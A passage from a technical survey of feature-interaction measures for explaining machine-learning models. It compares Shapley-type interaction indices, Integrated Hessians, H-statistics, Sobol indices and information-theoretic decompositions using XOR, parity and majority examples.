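where |S| is the number of attributes in S. For three attributes, this is v(123) − v(12) − v(13) − v(23) + v(1) + v(2) + v(3) − v(nothing). Each coefficient contains only what the smaller sets leave unexplained, so adding up the coefficients of S and all its subsets gives v(S) again. Dividing each coefficient equally among its members gives the Shapley values.

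Fumagalli and colleagues prove that if the value function averages over unknown attributes, the Möbius coefficients at an input equal the functional ANOVA terms at that input. The coefficients are therefore complete, but ten attributes have 1,024 of them. A pair's coefficient also describes only the case where no other attribute is known, so most indices average the second difference over different sets T of other known attributes.

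### Four ways to average

In 1999, Michel Grabisch and Marc Roubens defined the Shapley interaction index and the Banzhaf interaction index for sets of any size. *The Shapley Taylor Interaction Index* (Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Agarwal, 2019) and *Faith-Shap* (Tsai, Yeh and Ravikumar, 2022) each added an index that requires a cap on the size of the sets it scores. All four indices give zero to any set containing an attribute that never affects v, and equal scores to attributes that play the same role.

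For a pair among 11 attributes, the indices differ only in how much weight they give to each number of other known attributes. The table shows three of the ten possible numbers, with a cap of 2 where the index needs one:

| Index | None of the other 9 known | 4 known | All 9 known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | 10% | 10% | 10% |
| Shapley-Taylor | 18% | 11% | 2% |
| Faith-Shap | 5% | 14% | 5% |
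| Banzhaf interaction | 0.2% | 25% | 0.2% |

Each index follows from a different requirement:

- Shapley interaction index: a pair's score is the Shapley value of one attribute when the other is always present, minus its Shapley value when the other is always absent.
- Shapley-Taylor: all scores up to the cap add up to v(everything) − v(nothing), and interactions above the cap go only to sets of exactly the capped size.
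- Faith-Shap: the scores have the same total, and those inside any set S add up as closely as possible to v(S).
- Banzhaf interaction index: if two attributes merge into one, the merged attribute's score is the sum of their two scores, both alone and in combination with others.

"As closely as possible" means by a weighted least-squares fit. With a cap of 1, the fit gives the ordinary Shapley values, which is why Tsai and colleagues regard Faith-Shap as the natural extension of those values. Patel, Strobel and Zick (2020), in *High Dimensional Model Explanations*, argue for the Banzhaf index instead. It is the only index that satisfies the merging rule and three other properties: renaming attributes doesn't change the scores, the full set's score is its Möbius coefficient, and a set's score rises if its second difference (or the equivalent for larger sets) rises in some context and falls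 in none.

### Exclusive-or with averaging

When a classifier has only two attributes, there are no others that could be known, so all four indices equal the pair's Möbius coefficient. For XOR at (0,1), the averaging value function is 0.5 until both attributes are known, when it becomes 1. The interaction is therefore 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = +1/2. At an input with label 0, it is 0 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.5 = −1/2.

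The additive model (1 − x1 + x2)/2 has the same Shapley values as XOR at (0,1), but its interaction is zero, so a pair score distinguishes the two models.

The indices still differ in the scores they give single attributes. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, capped at order 2, give each attribute of XOR a score of 0 and the pair 1/2, so the scores add up to 1/2, which is how far the output is above its average. The Shapley interaction index keeps the ordinary Shapley values of 1/4 for the single attributes, so its scores add up to 1 and the interaction is counted twice. Subtracting half of the pair's score from each Shapley value removes the double counting and leaves 0 for each attribute.

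### Exclusive-or with a baseline

Suppose unknown attributes are set to 0 instead. At (1,1), v is 0 if neither attribute is known, 1 if only one is known, and 0 if both are. The interaction is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2. At the other three inputs, at least one attribute is already 0, so learning it changes nothing and the interaction is zero.

Fumagalli and colleagues give a formula that covers both calculations. If a function contains the term β·x1·x2, the interaction is β·(x1 − b1)·(x2 − b2), where b1 and b2 are the baseline values. For x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2, β is −2, so baselines of 0 give −2·x1·x2, and baselines of 1/2 give the ±1/2 found by averaging. This agreement holds whenever the attributes are independent and the formula contains no powers of a single attribute.

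A neural network need not follow that formula between the binary inputs. The two ReLU networks for XOR described earlier disagree at x1 = x2 = 0.5, so with that point as the baseline they have different interactions:

| Input | Averaging | Baseline (0, 0) | ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), baseline (0.5, 0.5) | ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), baseline (0.5, 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | −1/2 | 0 | 0 | −1 |
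| (0,1) | +1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,0) | +1/2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| (1,1) | −1/2 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

The first two columns are the same for both networks because those columns use only binary inputs. The last two also depend on each network's output when an attribute is half present, an input that may be meaningless.

An interaction index of zero can mean that two attributes don't interact, or that one of them is at its baseline. Someone who explains only (0,1) with a baseline of zeros would wrongly conclude that XOR has no interaction. The explanation at (1,1) is much more informative, because setting one or both attributes to 0 produces the other three rows of the truth table.

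A baseline is a reasonable choice when it stands for something real. Patel and colleagues give the example of loan applications, where a baseline of zeros means an applicant with no money and a baseline of averages means a typical applicant. With each baseline, the explanation answers a different question about the same rejection. Averaging seems better for finding interactions because its result doesn't depend on one arbitrarily chosen case.

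Averaging still depends on how often each input occurs. In the biased-coin example, where x2 is 1 in 90% of cases, the formula gives an interaction of ±0.1 when x2 is 1 and ±0.9 when x2 is 0. Explanations of typical cases would therefore make the XOR look weak.

### Parity of three attributes

For three-attribute parity with averaging, v stays at 0.5 until all three values are known. The Möbius coefficient of the triple is +1/2 if the label is 1 and −1/2 if it is 0. The coefficients of all pairs and single attributes are zero.

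The Shapley interaction index nevertheless gives every pair ±1/4. For x1 and x2, the second difference is 0 if x3 is unknown and ±1/2 if it is known, and the index averages the two. Here are the scores at an input with label 1:

| Index | Cap | Each attribute | Each pair | Triple |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley interaction | none | 1/6 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Banzhaf interaction | none | 1/8 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
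| Shapley-Taylor | 2 | 0 | 1/6 | – |
| Faith-Shap | 2 | −1/12 | 1/4 | – |
| Shapley-Taylor | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| Faith-Shap | 3 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (by Aghilar and colleagues) builds a theorem on this example. It divides the indices into "faithful" ones, including Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap, which give every pair zero, and "projective" ones, including the Shapley interaction index, which give every pair ±1/4. As stated, this is true only if the cap for the faithful indices is at least 3. With a cap of 2, Shapley-Taylor can assign the three-way effect only to the pairs, and its scores must still add up to 1/2, so each pair gets 1/6. Dhamdhere and colleagues derive that, for any three-way term c, Shapley-Taylor gives each pair c/3 and the Shapley interaction index gives each pair c/2.

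The theorem refers to a high cap only for a variant of the Shapley interaction index. Its proof includes the claim that the faithful indices calculate a pair's score without using any coefficient above order two. This is true of Shapley-Taylor whenever the cap is above 2, but not of Faith-Shap in general. For parity of four attributes with a cap of 3, Faith-Shap gives each pair −1/10 at an input with label 1, although every pair's Möbius coefficient is zero.

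The report therefore needs a score for the triple to identify parity, because pair scores alone can't. The model 1/2 + (s1·s2 + s1·s3 + s2·s3)/4, in signed coding, contains only pairwise interactions, yet at (1,1,1) the Shapley interaction index gives each of its pairs +1/4, the same as for parity. The triple's score is 0 for this model and 1/2 for parity.

Aghilar and colleagues conclude that a single number per pair is inadequate, and they replace it with separate unique, redundant and synergistic parts for each attribute. Their example supports the criticism of pair scores but doesn't show that signed scores must fail, because a signed score for the triple describes parity correctly. In practice, nobody knows in advance how large the scored groups must be, and going from pairs to triples raises the number of groups for 50 attributes from 1,225 to 19,600.

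Whether ±1/4 is a mistake depends on how an interaction is defined. Once x3 is known, x1 and x2 form an XOR or its complement, and the index averages over the cases where x3 is known and unknown. The sign of the score changes with the label, so averaging the signed scores over all inputs gives zero for every pair. A summary of the whole model should therefore average the absolute values.

### Two cases where the indices disagree

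A majority vote among three attributes has label 1 if at least two of them are 1. At (1,1,1), with a baseline of zeros, the second difference of a pair is +1 if the third attribute is set to its baseline of 0 and −1 if it keeps its value of 1. The Shapley interaction index averages these to zero. Dhamdhere and colleagues find this unexpected, because it takes two votes to form a majority. Their own index, limited to interactions of at most two attributes, gives each pair 1/3 and each single attribute 0, and they conclude that majority functions consist entirely of interactions.

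The signed formula for the majority vote suggests otherwise:

1/2 + (s1 + s2 + s3)/4 − s1·s2·s3/4

It has three main effects and a three-way interaction but no pairwise ones, so a pair can reasonably be scored zero. Faith-Shap, also capped at order 2, gives each pair 0 and each attribute 1/3, the reverse of Shapley-Taylor's scores. Neither index can show the three-way interaction under that cap.

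Tsai and colleagues give a clearer example against Shapley-Taylor. Eleven people work on a task that needs at least two of them. A group of two or more produces one unit per person, minus 0.1 for every pair in the group, because some pairs don't cooperate. The effects are naturally described as about 1 per person and −0.1 per pair. Faith-Shap gives 0.95 and −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives 0 and +0.1, so it has the wrong sign for the pairs.

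The error comes from the weights. When the first two people join, the output rises from 0 to 1.9, a second difference of +1.9. Shapley-Taylor gives this situation 18% of the weight, compared with 5% in Faith-Shap. With a penalty of 0.2 per pair, all of Shapley-Taylor's scores are zero, because neither the full team nor any individual alone then produces anything.

Shapley-Taylor is useful when the cap on interaction order is at least as high as the true order, because it then reproduces the Möbius coefficients. When the cap may be too low, Faith-Shap seems the safer choice, because it is fitted to the model's output for sets of every size. The Shapley interaction index is adequate for ranking pairs, but not for adding up their effects.

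### Integrated Hessians

Janizek and colleagues noticed that an attribute's Integrated Gradients score is itself a smooth function of the input, so one can apply Integrated Gradients to it again. The result, Integrated Hessians, measures how much attribute j contributes to the score of attribute i. For two different attributes it is

Γij = (xi − bi)·(xj − bj) · ∫∫ αβ · f″ij(b + αβ(x − b)) dα dβ

where b is the baseline, α and β run from 0 to 1, and f″ij is the rate at which the slope in xi changes with xj.

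For x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 with a baseline of zeros, the calculation takes two steps:

1. Integrated Gradients gives x1 the score x1 − x1·x2, which is 0 at (1,1).
2. Applying it to that score assigns −1/2 to x2 and +1/2 to x1 itself.

The score of x2 splits in the same way, so the two interaction terms add up to −1 and the two self-terms to +1. All four terms sum to 0, which is the difference between the outputs at (1,1) and (0,0), as the method guarantees. Setting attributes to the baseline gave the pair −2, but here it gets −1 because splitting the scores leaves half of the product's contribution in the self-terms. At (0,0) all four terms are zero, so Integrated Hessians distinguishes the two inputs that Integrated Gradients could not.

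Integrating along a path matters because a trained network's output is often flat around the inputs. Methods that use only the second derivatives at the input would find no interaction there, even for XOR.

ReLU networks pose a further problem. They consist of flat pieces, so their second derivatives are zero except at the bends. Janizek and colleagues replace each ReLU with SoftPlus, a smooth curve log(1 + e^(kz))/k that approaches the ReLU as k grows. This requires no retraining and barely changes the outputs.

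However, the interaction scores can change a great deal. For the network ReLU(x1 + x2) − 2·ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1), the interaction term at (1,1) approaches −0.35 as k grows. For ReLU(x1 − x2) + ReLU(x2 − x1), which has the same truth table, the term equals −k/8, or −1.25 for k = 10 and −12.5 for k = 100. The self-terms grow equally large with the opposite sign, so the total stays at zero. This case is extreme because the straight line from (0,0) to (1,1) runs exactly along the bend of both units. But it shows that a correct total does not guarantee a meaningful interaction score, so the calculation is worth repeating with a different k.

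### Descriptions with AND and OR terms

With a baseline, the Möbius coefficient of a set can also be read as the weight of an AND term, which counts only if every attribute in the set keeps its actual value. In *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions*, Ren, Xu and colleagues (2024) add OR terms, which count if at least one attribute in the set keeps its value. They divide the network's output into a part for each kind of term, choosing the division that minimizes the sum of the absolute weights.

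For XOR at (1,1), with a baseline of zeros, the AND terms are simply the three terms of x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2. With OR terms allowed, two are enough: +1 for "x1 or x2" and −1 for "x1 and x2". The classic threshold network with two hidden units makes the same subtraction. Parity of three attributes needs seven AND terms, or five terms if both kinds are allowed:

2·(x1 or x2 or x3) + 2·(x1 and x2 and x3) − x1 − x2 − x3

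A reader has to recognise several terms with opposite signs as one interaction, which signed coding would write as a single product.

Ren and colleagues emphasise that the terms match the network's output exactly on every masked version of the input. For n attributes there are 2^n masked versions and at least as many adjustable weights, so an exact match exists for every function. A match therefore can't show that the network computes these terms. The two ReLU networks for XOR have the same AND-OR description at (1,1), although their hidden units do different things.

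The more substantial claim is that few terms have large weights. The proof assumes that the network encodes no highly complex interactions, and that its average confidence falls steadily, and not too fast, as more attributes are masked. XOR violates the second assumption. At (1,1) the output is 0, masking one attribute changes it to 1, and masking both changes it back to 0. The proof therefore doesn't guarantee a short description for parity-like functions, which have the longest descriptions of this kind.

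The choice of terms also affects the apparent order of an interaction. Ren and colleagues tracked the order of AND and OR terms, meaning the number of attributes in each term, while training image, text and point-cloud networks. The networks first lost their initial terms of medium and high order, then learned terms of increasing order. This second phase began at about the time the gap between training and test loss started to grow. But the order of the terms can differ from the order of the interaction they represent. Parity of ten attributes is one interaction of order ten, yet at the input with ten ones it has AND terms of every order from one to ten, and the total weight at each order is largest at order seven.

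### The cost of exact calculation

Computing an exact index requires v for every set of attributes, which means 1,024 sets for ten attributes and about a million for 20. Each set takes one evaluation of the model with a fixed baseline, but averaging takes one for each random draw. A standard bound, which Aghilar and colleagues also use, implies that 738 draws are enough to estimate an average between 0 and 1 to within 0.05 with 95% probability. Explaining one input with 20 attributes would then take about 770 million evaluations.

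Interaction indices can be calculated faster for trees because each leaf depends only on the attributes tested on the way to it. *Beyond TreeSHAP* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2024) presented TreeSHAP-IQ, which calculates the Shapley interaction index for sets of any size in one pass through each tree. An ensemble's scores are the sums of its trees' scores. For sets of s attributes out of n, the work grows in proportion to the number of leaves, the depth and the number of ways to choose s − 1 attributes from n − 1. With 20 attributes, this last factor is 19 for pairs and 171 for triples. TreeSHAP-IQ was about 10,000 times faster than trying all sets on a dataset with 20 attributes, but no faster on one with eight.

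TreeSHAP-IQ uses its own value function, which follows both branches when a tree tests an unknown attribute and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. The result can depend on how the tree is built. Suppose x1 and x2 are each 1 half the time but agree 90% of the time, and a tree for XOR tests x1 first. At (1,1), the Shapley values are −0.25 for x1 and +0.15 for x2. A tree that tests x2 first computes the same function, but its Shapley values are +0.15 for x1 and −0.25 for x2. The interaction is −0.5 for both trees.

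The results are exact only for the trained tree. If greedy splitting never picked the attributes of an XOR, their interaction in the tree is zero, however strong it is in the data. Muschalik and colleagues suggest choosing the maximum order by checking where the scores approach zero. For one prediction in the German Credit data, the scores were small at order five and almost zero at orders six and seven. This method assumes that interactions weaken as the order rises, which is false for parity.

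### Sampling and tensor networks

For other models, the usual approach is to evaluate a random sample of sets. This has a better chance of detecting parity than greedy splitting does. A random set contains all the attributes of a hidden three-way parity with probability 1/8, however many irrelevant attributes there are, but the probability falls to 1/1,024 for a ten-way parity.

Aghilar and colleagues reduce the noise by using the same random values for the unknown attributes in all four terms of a second difference. For AND at (1,1), this lowers the variance from 11/16 to 3/16. For XOR, the purest interaction, the variance stays at 3/4 because the terms are uncorrelated, so their errors don't cancel.

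Integrated Hessians scales better with the number of attributes because a graphics processor can calculate many second derivatives in parallel. In 2020, Janizek and colleagues timed their method and several others on a five-layer network, calculating all pairwise interactions for 1,000 inputs. Integrated Hessians was slower than the others with few attributes. With 500 attributes, they estimated that even a rough 200-sample estimate of the Shapley interaction index would take 1,000 hours.

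A newer approach fits a surrogate whose interactions are easy to calculate. *Tractable Shapley Values and Interactions via Tensor Networks* (Heidari, Li and Rabusseau, 2026) uses a tensor network, which stores an enormous table of coefficients as a chain or tree of small tables. The surrogate's formula contains products of different attributes (or of learned transformations of them) but no powers of any one of them. One can therefore scale many attributes by a common factor t and find the combined effect of all attribute sets of each size.

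For example, for XOR at (1,1) with a baseline of zeros, replacing both attributes by t turns x1 + x2 − 2·x1·x2 into 2t − 2t². The coefficient of t is the sum of the two single effects, and the coefficient of t² is the interaction. The values at t = 0, 1/2 and 1 determine both coefficients. In general, the number of evaluations needed for one score grows with n instead of 2^n.

On artificial functions that satisfied these assumptions, the method, called TN-SHAP, took 3.5 milliseconds per input with ten attributes and 19.7 milliseconds with 50. KernelSHAP-IQ, a sampling method from 2024, took 18.7 and 447.3 milliseconds, respectively. These times do not include fitting the surrogate.

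Accuracy on real data was much lower for interactions than for single attributes. Heidari and colleagues explained a neural network trained on the Diabetes data and compared the scores with exact ones, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones:

| Method | Time for pairs | Single attributes | Pairs | Triples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TN-SHAP | 4 ms, or 69 ms with fitting | 0.99 | 0.64 | 0.14 |
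| KernelSHAP-IQ, 100 evaluations | 88 ms | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.09 |
| KernelSHAP-IQ, 1,000 evaluations | 633 ms | 0.98 | 0.63 | 0.18 |

The fitting time assumes that about 100 neighbouring inputs share one surrogate. For pairs, TN-SHAP matched the larger sample in about a ninth of the time. Neither method recovered the triples.

Part of the reason is that errors accumulate. If the surrogate's value for each set is off by at most ε, the score of a single attribute can be off by up to 2ε, that of a pair by 4ε and that of a triple by 8ε. The surrogate's rank, which sets the size of its small tables, also matters. In a test on an artificial function, a surrogate of rank 3 explained 96% of the variation in the single scores but only 74% in the triple scores, while rank 5 explained at least 99% of both. A surrogate that predicts single effects almost perfectly can therefore still be too small to represent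 a three-way parity, so it is sensible to increase the rank until the triple scores stop changing.

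## Measures based on variance and on information

Interaction indices explain one prediction at a time. To describe an interaction across all inputs, one can measure how much of the variance in a model's output comes from it, or how much information the attributes jointly provide about the label in the data. These measures can differ widely. If the data follow XOR but a greedy tree has stopped at a single leaf, the tree's output never varies, although the two attributes together determine the label. Flipping 10% of the labels at random reduces the information the attributes provide about the label from 1 bit to 0.53 bits, but a network that has learned XOR still computes a pure interaction.

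### Sobol indices

Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol, are the shares of a function's variance in the functional ANOVA of independent attributes:

- The first-order index of x1 is the share that comes from its main effect.
- The index of a set is the share that comes from the interaction of exactly those attributes.
- The total index of x1 adds up every share that involves x1, so it covers the main effect and all interactions.

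| Function | First-order, x1 | First-order, x2 | Pair | Total, x1 | Total, x2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, with x2 = 1 in 90% of cases | 0.64 | 0 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |

The total indices of XOR add up to 2 because the whole interaction counts towards both attributes. For three-attribute parity, all first-order and pair indices are 0, the index of the triple is 1, and each attribute has a total index of 1.

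One can estimate the total index of x1 without searching through sets of attributes. One repeatedly draws a random input, redraws only x1 and squares the change in the output. Half the average of these squares, divided by the variance of the output, is the total index. For XOR, redrawing x1 changes its value half the time, and each change flips the output. The average is therefore 1/2, and half of it equals the variance of XOR, 1/4, so the index is 1. The same procedure gives 1 for every attribute of a ten-attribute parity. A gap between an attribute's total and first-order indices reveals interactions of any order, but doesn't show which other attributes take part.

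### The H-statistic

Jerome Friedman and Bogdan Popescu introduced the H-statistic in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles* (2008). It uses partial dependence, the model's average output when some attributes are fixed and the rest vary. Let F be the model's output, F₁ and F₂ its partial dependence on x1 and x2, F₁₂ its partial dependence on both, and F₋₁ its partial dependence on everything except x1, all shifted to have mean zero. The statistics for a pair and for one attribute against the rest are

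H₁₂² = average of (F₁₂ − F₁ − F₂)² / average of F₁₂²

H₁² = average of (F − F₁ − F₋₁)² / average of F²

where the averages run over the data. A similar statistic for three attributes measures what remains of their joint partial dependence after the single and pairwise effects.

If the attributes are independent, all of these follow from the Sobol indices. The squared H of a pair is the pair's second-order index divided by the sum of that index and the two first-order indices. The squared H of one attribute against the rest is its total index minus its first-order index.

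| Function | H² of a pair | H² of one attribute against the rest | H² of the triple |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1/3 | 1/3 | – |
| XOR | 1 | 1 | – |
| Majority of three | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Parity of three | 0/0 | 1 | 1 |

For parity, the partial dependence on any two attributes is constant, so the numerator and the denominator for a pair are both zero. In a trained network they will be tiny but not exactly zero, so their ratio could take almost any value.

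This affects the search that Friedman and Popescu recommend. They first look for attributes with a high H against the rest, then use the pair statistic to find their partners, and examine triples only when an attribute seems to interact with several others. On parity, the first step succeeds, but the second fails because there are no pairwise effects to detect. If an attribute's H against the rest is close to 1 and all its pairwise effects are negligible in absolute terms, it would be better to conclude that the attribute takes part in a higher-order interaction.

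### False alarms

The pair statistic H compares an interaction with the joint effect of the same two attributes, so a tiny interaction can have a high H if neither attribute has much effect on its own. In a model with the score 1/2 + s1·s2·s3/2 + 0.01·s1·s2 in signed coding, the pair of x1 and x2 has an H of exactly 1, but its interaction accounts for only 0.04% of the variance.

Noise can produce an H just as high. Suppose a model has fitted only noise on two irrelevant binary attributes, with independent, normally distributed errors of equal variance in all four cells. On average, the noise divides equally between the two main effects and the interaction. H is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1, so one such pair in ten will have an H above 0.9.

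Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy (2018), in *A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure*, ran into this problem. They simulated 500 cases with ten independent attributes between 0 and 1 and the outcome

10·sin(π·x1·x2) + 20·(x3 − 0.5)² + 10·x4 + 5·x5 + noise

and fitted boosted trees. The only interaction is between x1 and x2. The H-statistic instead ranked x8 with x9 and x7 with x10 highest, although none of these attributes affects the outcome. The result surprised Greenwell and colleagues, but the formula suggests an explanation. Most of the joint effect of x1 and x2 consists of main effects. In the true function, the interaction makes up only 16% of it, which gives an H of 0.40, and noise can easily exceed that.

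They proposed a different measure, which did rank the true pair first. It calculates how widely the partial dependence of x1 varies for each value of x2, takes the standard deviation of these spreads, repeats this with the attributes swapped, and averages the two results. But XOR gets a score of zero, because the output rises with x1 when x2 is 0 and falls by the same amount when x2 is 1, so the spread is the same in both cases. AND gets a positive score because x1 affects the output only when x2 is 1. *Feature Interaction* states that a score of zero means two attributes do not interact, but XOR is a counterexample.

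A simpler remedy is to leave out the denominator. The documentation of the R package *hstats* recommends the square root of the numerator for comparing pairs. This unnormalized H is in the units of the output. For the house prices with an interaction, it is 25,000, while the squared H is 1/14. *Feature Interaction* recommends the same, but its formula sums the squares without dividing by the number of cases, so the result grows with the sample size. Another option, from Friedman and Popescu, is to divide by the variance of the whole model, which gives the pair in the near-parity example a squared H of 0.0004 instead of 1.

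Correlated attributes cause two further problems, one of which is in the model itself. If the outcome depends nonlinearly on x1 and another attribute is nearly a copy of x1, a model can approximate the curve with an interaction between the two. Friedman and Popescu warn that even a highly accurate model can contain substantial interactions that are absent from the process that generated the data. *Fitting Prediction Rule Ensembles with R Package pre* (2017) similarly notes that a rule with several attributes may reflect only the main effects of correlated ones. To discourage such interactions in trees, Friedman and Popescu give a bonus to splits on attributes already used on the same path, and make this bonus as large as they can without losing accuracy.

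The other problem is that partial dependence uses combinations of values that may never occur. In the earlier example, x1 means "the car is red" and x2 means "the car is blue". Suppose that the three possible inputs are equally frequent, and that the model outputs 0 for (0,0), 1 for (0,1) and (1,0), and some number M for the impossible input (1,1). Then

H₁₂² = (M − 2)²/9

The squared H is 0 for x1 + x2, where M is 2. It is 1/9 for OR and 4/9 for XOR, although the three functions are equal on every car that exists. If M is 8, the squared H is 4, which makes no sense as a share of variance. The documentation of *hstats* attributes values above 1 to this kind of extrapolation.

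The statistic also takes a lot of computation. According to *Feature Interaction*, a pair of attributes can require up to 2n² model evaluations for n cases, or half a million for the 500 cases that hstats samples by default. Using fewer cases makes the result less stable.

### Significance tests

Since noise alone can produce a large H, it helps to know which values would be surprising if there were no interaction. Friedman and Popescu estimate this in four steps:

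1. Fit an additive model to the data.
2. Create artificial datasets with the same attributes, but with labels that follow the additive model plus its shuffled errors. (For classification, draw the labels at random with the additive model's probabilities.)
3. Train the full model again on each artificial dataset and calculate H.
4. Compare the original H with these values.

The obstacle to using the test seems to be step 3, since someone who can only query a finished classifier cannot retrain it. *Feature Interaction* instead describes the test as specific to certain types of model because not every type can be made additive, but Friedman and Popescu allow any additive model in step 1.

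For XOR, the test works better with the unnormalized H. The additive fit is a constant, so the artificial labels are coin tosses. If x1 and x2 are the only attributes and the model can represent any function of them, the artificial values of H are spread evenly between 0 and 1, by the noise argument above. H must then exceed 0.95 to be significant at the 5% level. The unnormalized artificial values shrink towards zero as the dataset grows, so a real XOR is easy to distinguish from them.

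*Interaction Difference Hypothesis Test for Prediction Models* (Welchowski and Edelmann, 2024) presents a test for interactions that needs no retraining. The test compares the variance of the model's output with that of a version without interactions, built from partial dependence functions. These variances are 1/4 and 0 for XOR, and 3/16 and 2/16 for AND. Their difference equals the covariance between the sum and the difference of the two outputs, so a standard Z-test can check whether it is zero.

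In simulations with five attributes and correctly specified linear models, the test had a false positive rate of about 5%. When the attributes had little or no correlation, 200 cases were enough to detect the interactions about 80% of the time. Stronger correlation lowered this rate. The test was also weaker when only one interaction was present among many attributes. With 30 weakly correlated attributes and 1,000 cases, the test statistic had the wrong sign in about a quarter of the runs. These are favourable conditions, and Welchowski and Edelmann note that such a test is unnecessary for a linear model.

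The test can fail when attributes are strongly dependent, because it compares variances and not the outputs themselves. The car example with M = −4 is an extreme case. On every possible input, the version without interactions deviates from the mean by exactly as much as the model does, but in the opposite direction. The variances are therefore equal and the test finds no interaction, although H is 2.

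Welchowski and Edelmann also propose a variant that checks whether removing the interactions increases the prediction error. For XOR, the mean squared error rises from 0 to 1/4. Because it uses the labels, this variant can distinguish an interaction that the data support from one that is only in the model.

### Mutual information and interaction information

One can also look for interactions in the data without training a model. The mutual information I(x1; y) between an attribute and the label is the information gain that decision trees use to choose a split. In general,

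I(x; y) = sum over all values of p(x, y)·log2( p(x, y) / (p(x)·p(y)) )

It is zero if and only if x and y are independent. Treating x1 and x2 as one attribute with four values gives I(x1, x2; y), the information they provide together. Interaction information is the difference between this and what they provide separately:

I(x1, x2; y) − I(x1; y) − I(x2; y)

(Some authors reverse the sign.) Here it is in bits for several small examples:

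| Label and attributes | x1 alone | x2 alone | Both | Interaction information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.19 |
| XOR | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| XOR, with x2 = 1 in 90% of cases | 0.53 | 0 | 1 | 0.47 |
| Label equals x1, and x2 is a copy of x1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 |
| AND, with fair attributes that agree in 2/3 of cases | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.92 | 0 |

In the early 2000s Aleks Jakulin and Ivan Bratko applied this measure to pairs of attributes in classification data. They interpreted a positive value as synergy, meaning that a classifier should consider the two attributes together, and a negative value as redundancy, meaning that a naive Bayes classifier would count the same evidence twice.

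The last row of the table shows the weakness of this reading. Two fair attributes agree in two thirds of cases, and the label is their AND. The label is 1 in a third of cases, so its entropy is 0.92 bits, and each attribute provides exactly half of that. The two halves add up to the total, as we would expect if the attributes contributed separately. But AND is an interaction, and the squared H of the pair is 1/4.

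Redundancy and synergy can cancel in the interaction information. Let a, b and c be independent fair coins. The attribute x1 consists of a and c, the attribute x2 consists of b and c, and the label has four classes, given by c and a XOR b. Each attribute alone provides 1 bit about the label, because it reveals c. Together they provide 2 bits, because they also reveal a XOR b. The interaction information is 2 − 1 − 1 = 0, because the 1 bit of redundancy from c offsets the 1 bit of synergy from the XOR.

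Three attributes need a longer formula, built like the Möbius coefficient of a triple:

I(x1, x2, x3; y) − I(x1, x2; y) − I(x1, x3; y) − I(x2, x3; y) + I(x1; y) + I(x2; y) + I(x3; y)

For three-attribute parity, only the first term is nonzero, and the result is 1 bit. If the label is x1 XOR x2 and x3 is irrelevant, the first two terms are both 1 and cancel, so the result is 0. If x3 is a copy of x2, the pair of x1 and x3 also determines the label, and the result is −1. The value for three attributes can therefore be zero even when two of them interact, so one has to calculate the measure for the smaller sets as well.

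### Partial information decomposition

To keep synergy and redundancy apart, Paul Williams and Randall Beer proposed partial information decomposition in 2010. It splits the information that two attributes provide into four parts: U1 and U2, which only x1 or only x2 provides, the redundant part R, which either provides on its own, and the synergistic part S, which only both together provide. The parts satisfy three equations:

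- I(x1; y) = U1 + R
- I(x2; y) = U2 + R
- I(x1, x2; y) = U1 + U2 + R + S

Subtracting the first two from the third shows that interaction information equals S − R. In the example with three coins, S and R are both 1 bit. For the AND with a score of zero, both are 0.46 bits under Williams and Beer's definition.

Three equations cannot determine four unknowns, so the decomposition also needs a definition of redundancy, and researchers disagree about which to use. Suppose that x1 and x2 are independent fair coins and the label has four classes, one for each combination. For each class, Williams and Beer calculate how much each attribute tells us about it and count the smaller amount as redundant. Here both amounts are always 1 bit, so they get 1 bit of redundancy and 1 bit of synergy. This seems wrong, because the two attributes give different information about the label. Under a definition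 that Nils Bertschinger and colleagues published in 2014, each attribute provides 1 bit of unique information, and there is no redundancy or synergy.

This dispute does not affect the result for XOR. The parts cannot be negative, so redundancy cannot exceed the information that either attribute provides alone. In XOR, each attribute alone provides none, so the whole bit must be synergy. The decomposition becomes hard to read with more attributes, because it has 18 parts for three attributes and 166 for four.

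### Unique, redundant and synergistic parts for a trained model

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions*, the 2026 paper by Potito Aghilar and colleagues, applies these three categories to a trained model. It builds on an earlier method that trains a new model for every set of attributes, which shows what some model could learn from them. Aghilar and colleagues keep the model fixed, because they want to know what it actually uses. They replace unknown attributes with random background values and measure the resulting loss. The gain from x1 is the reduction in loss when its true value becomes known, and it depends on which other attributes are already known. Three quantities follow from these gains:

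- The unique part U is the smallest gain in any context.
- The redundant part R is the gain when nothing else is known, minus the smallest gain.
- The synergistic part S is the largest gain in any context, minus the gain when nothing else is known.

For three-attribute parity with squared loss, a model that computes the label correctly is wrong half the time as long as any attribute is unknown:

| Other attributes known | Loss without x1 | Loss with x1 | Gain |
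|---|---|---|---|
| none | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 or x3 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| x2 and x3 | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

For x1, the smallest gain is 0, the gain alone is 0 and the largest gain is 1/2, so the parts are (0, 0, 1/2). By symmetry, the same is true of x2 and x3. This correctly shows that each attribute matters only in combination with others. But XOR also gives (0, 0, 1/2), so one can't tell from the three numbers how many attributes interact. The paper also defines a synergy score for pairs, the largest second difference of the loss in any context. It is 1/2 for a pair in both XOR and three-attribute parity. This score projects a three-way effect onto pairs, which the paper criticises other indices for doing.

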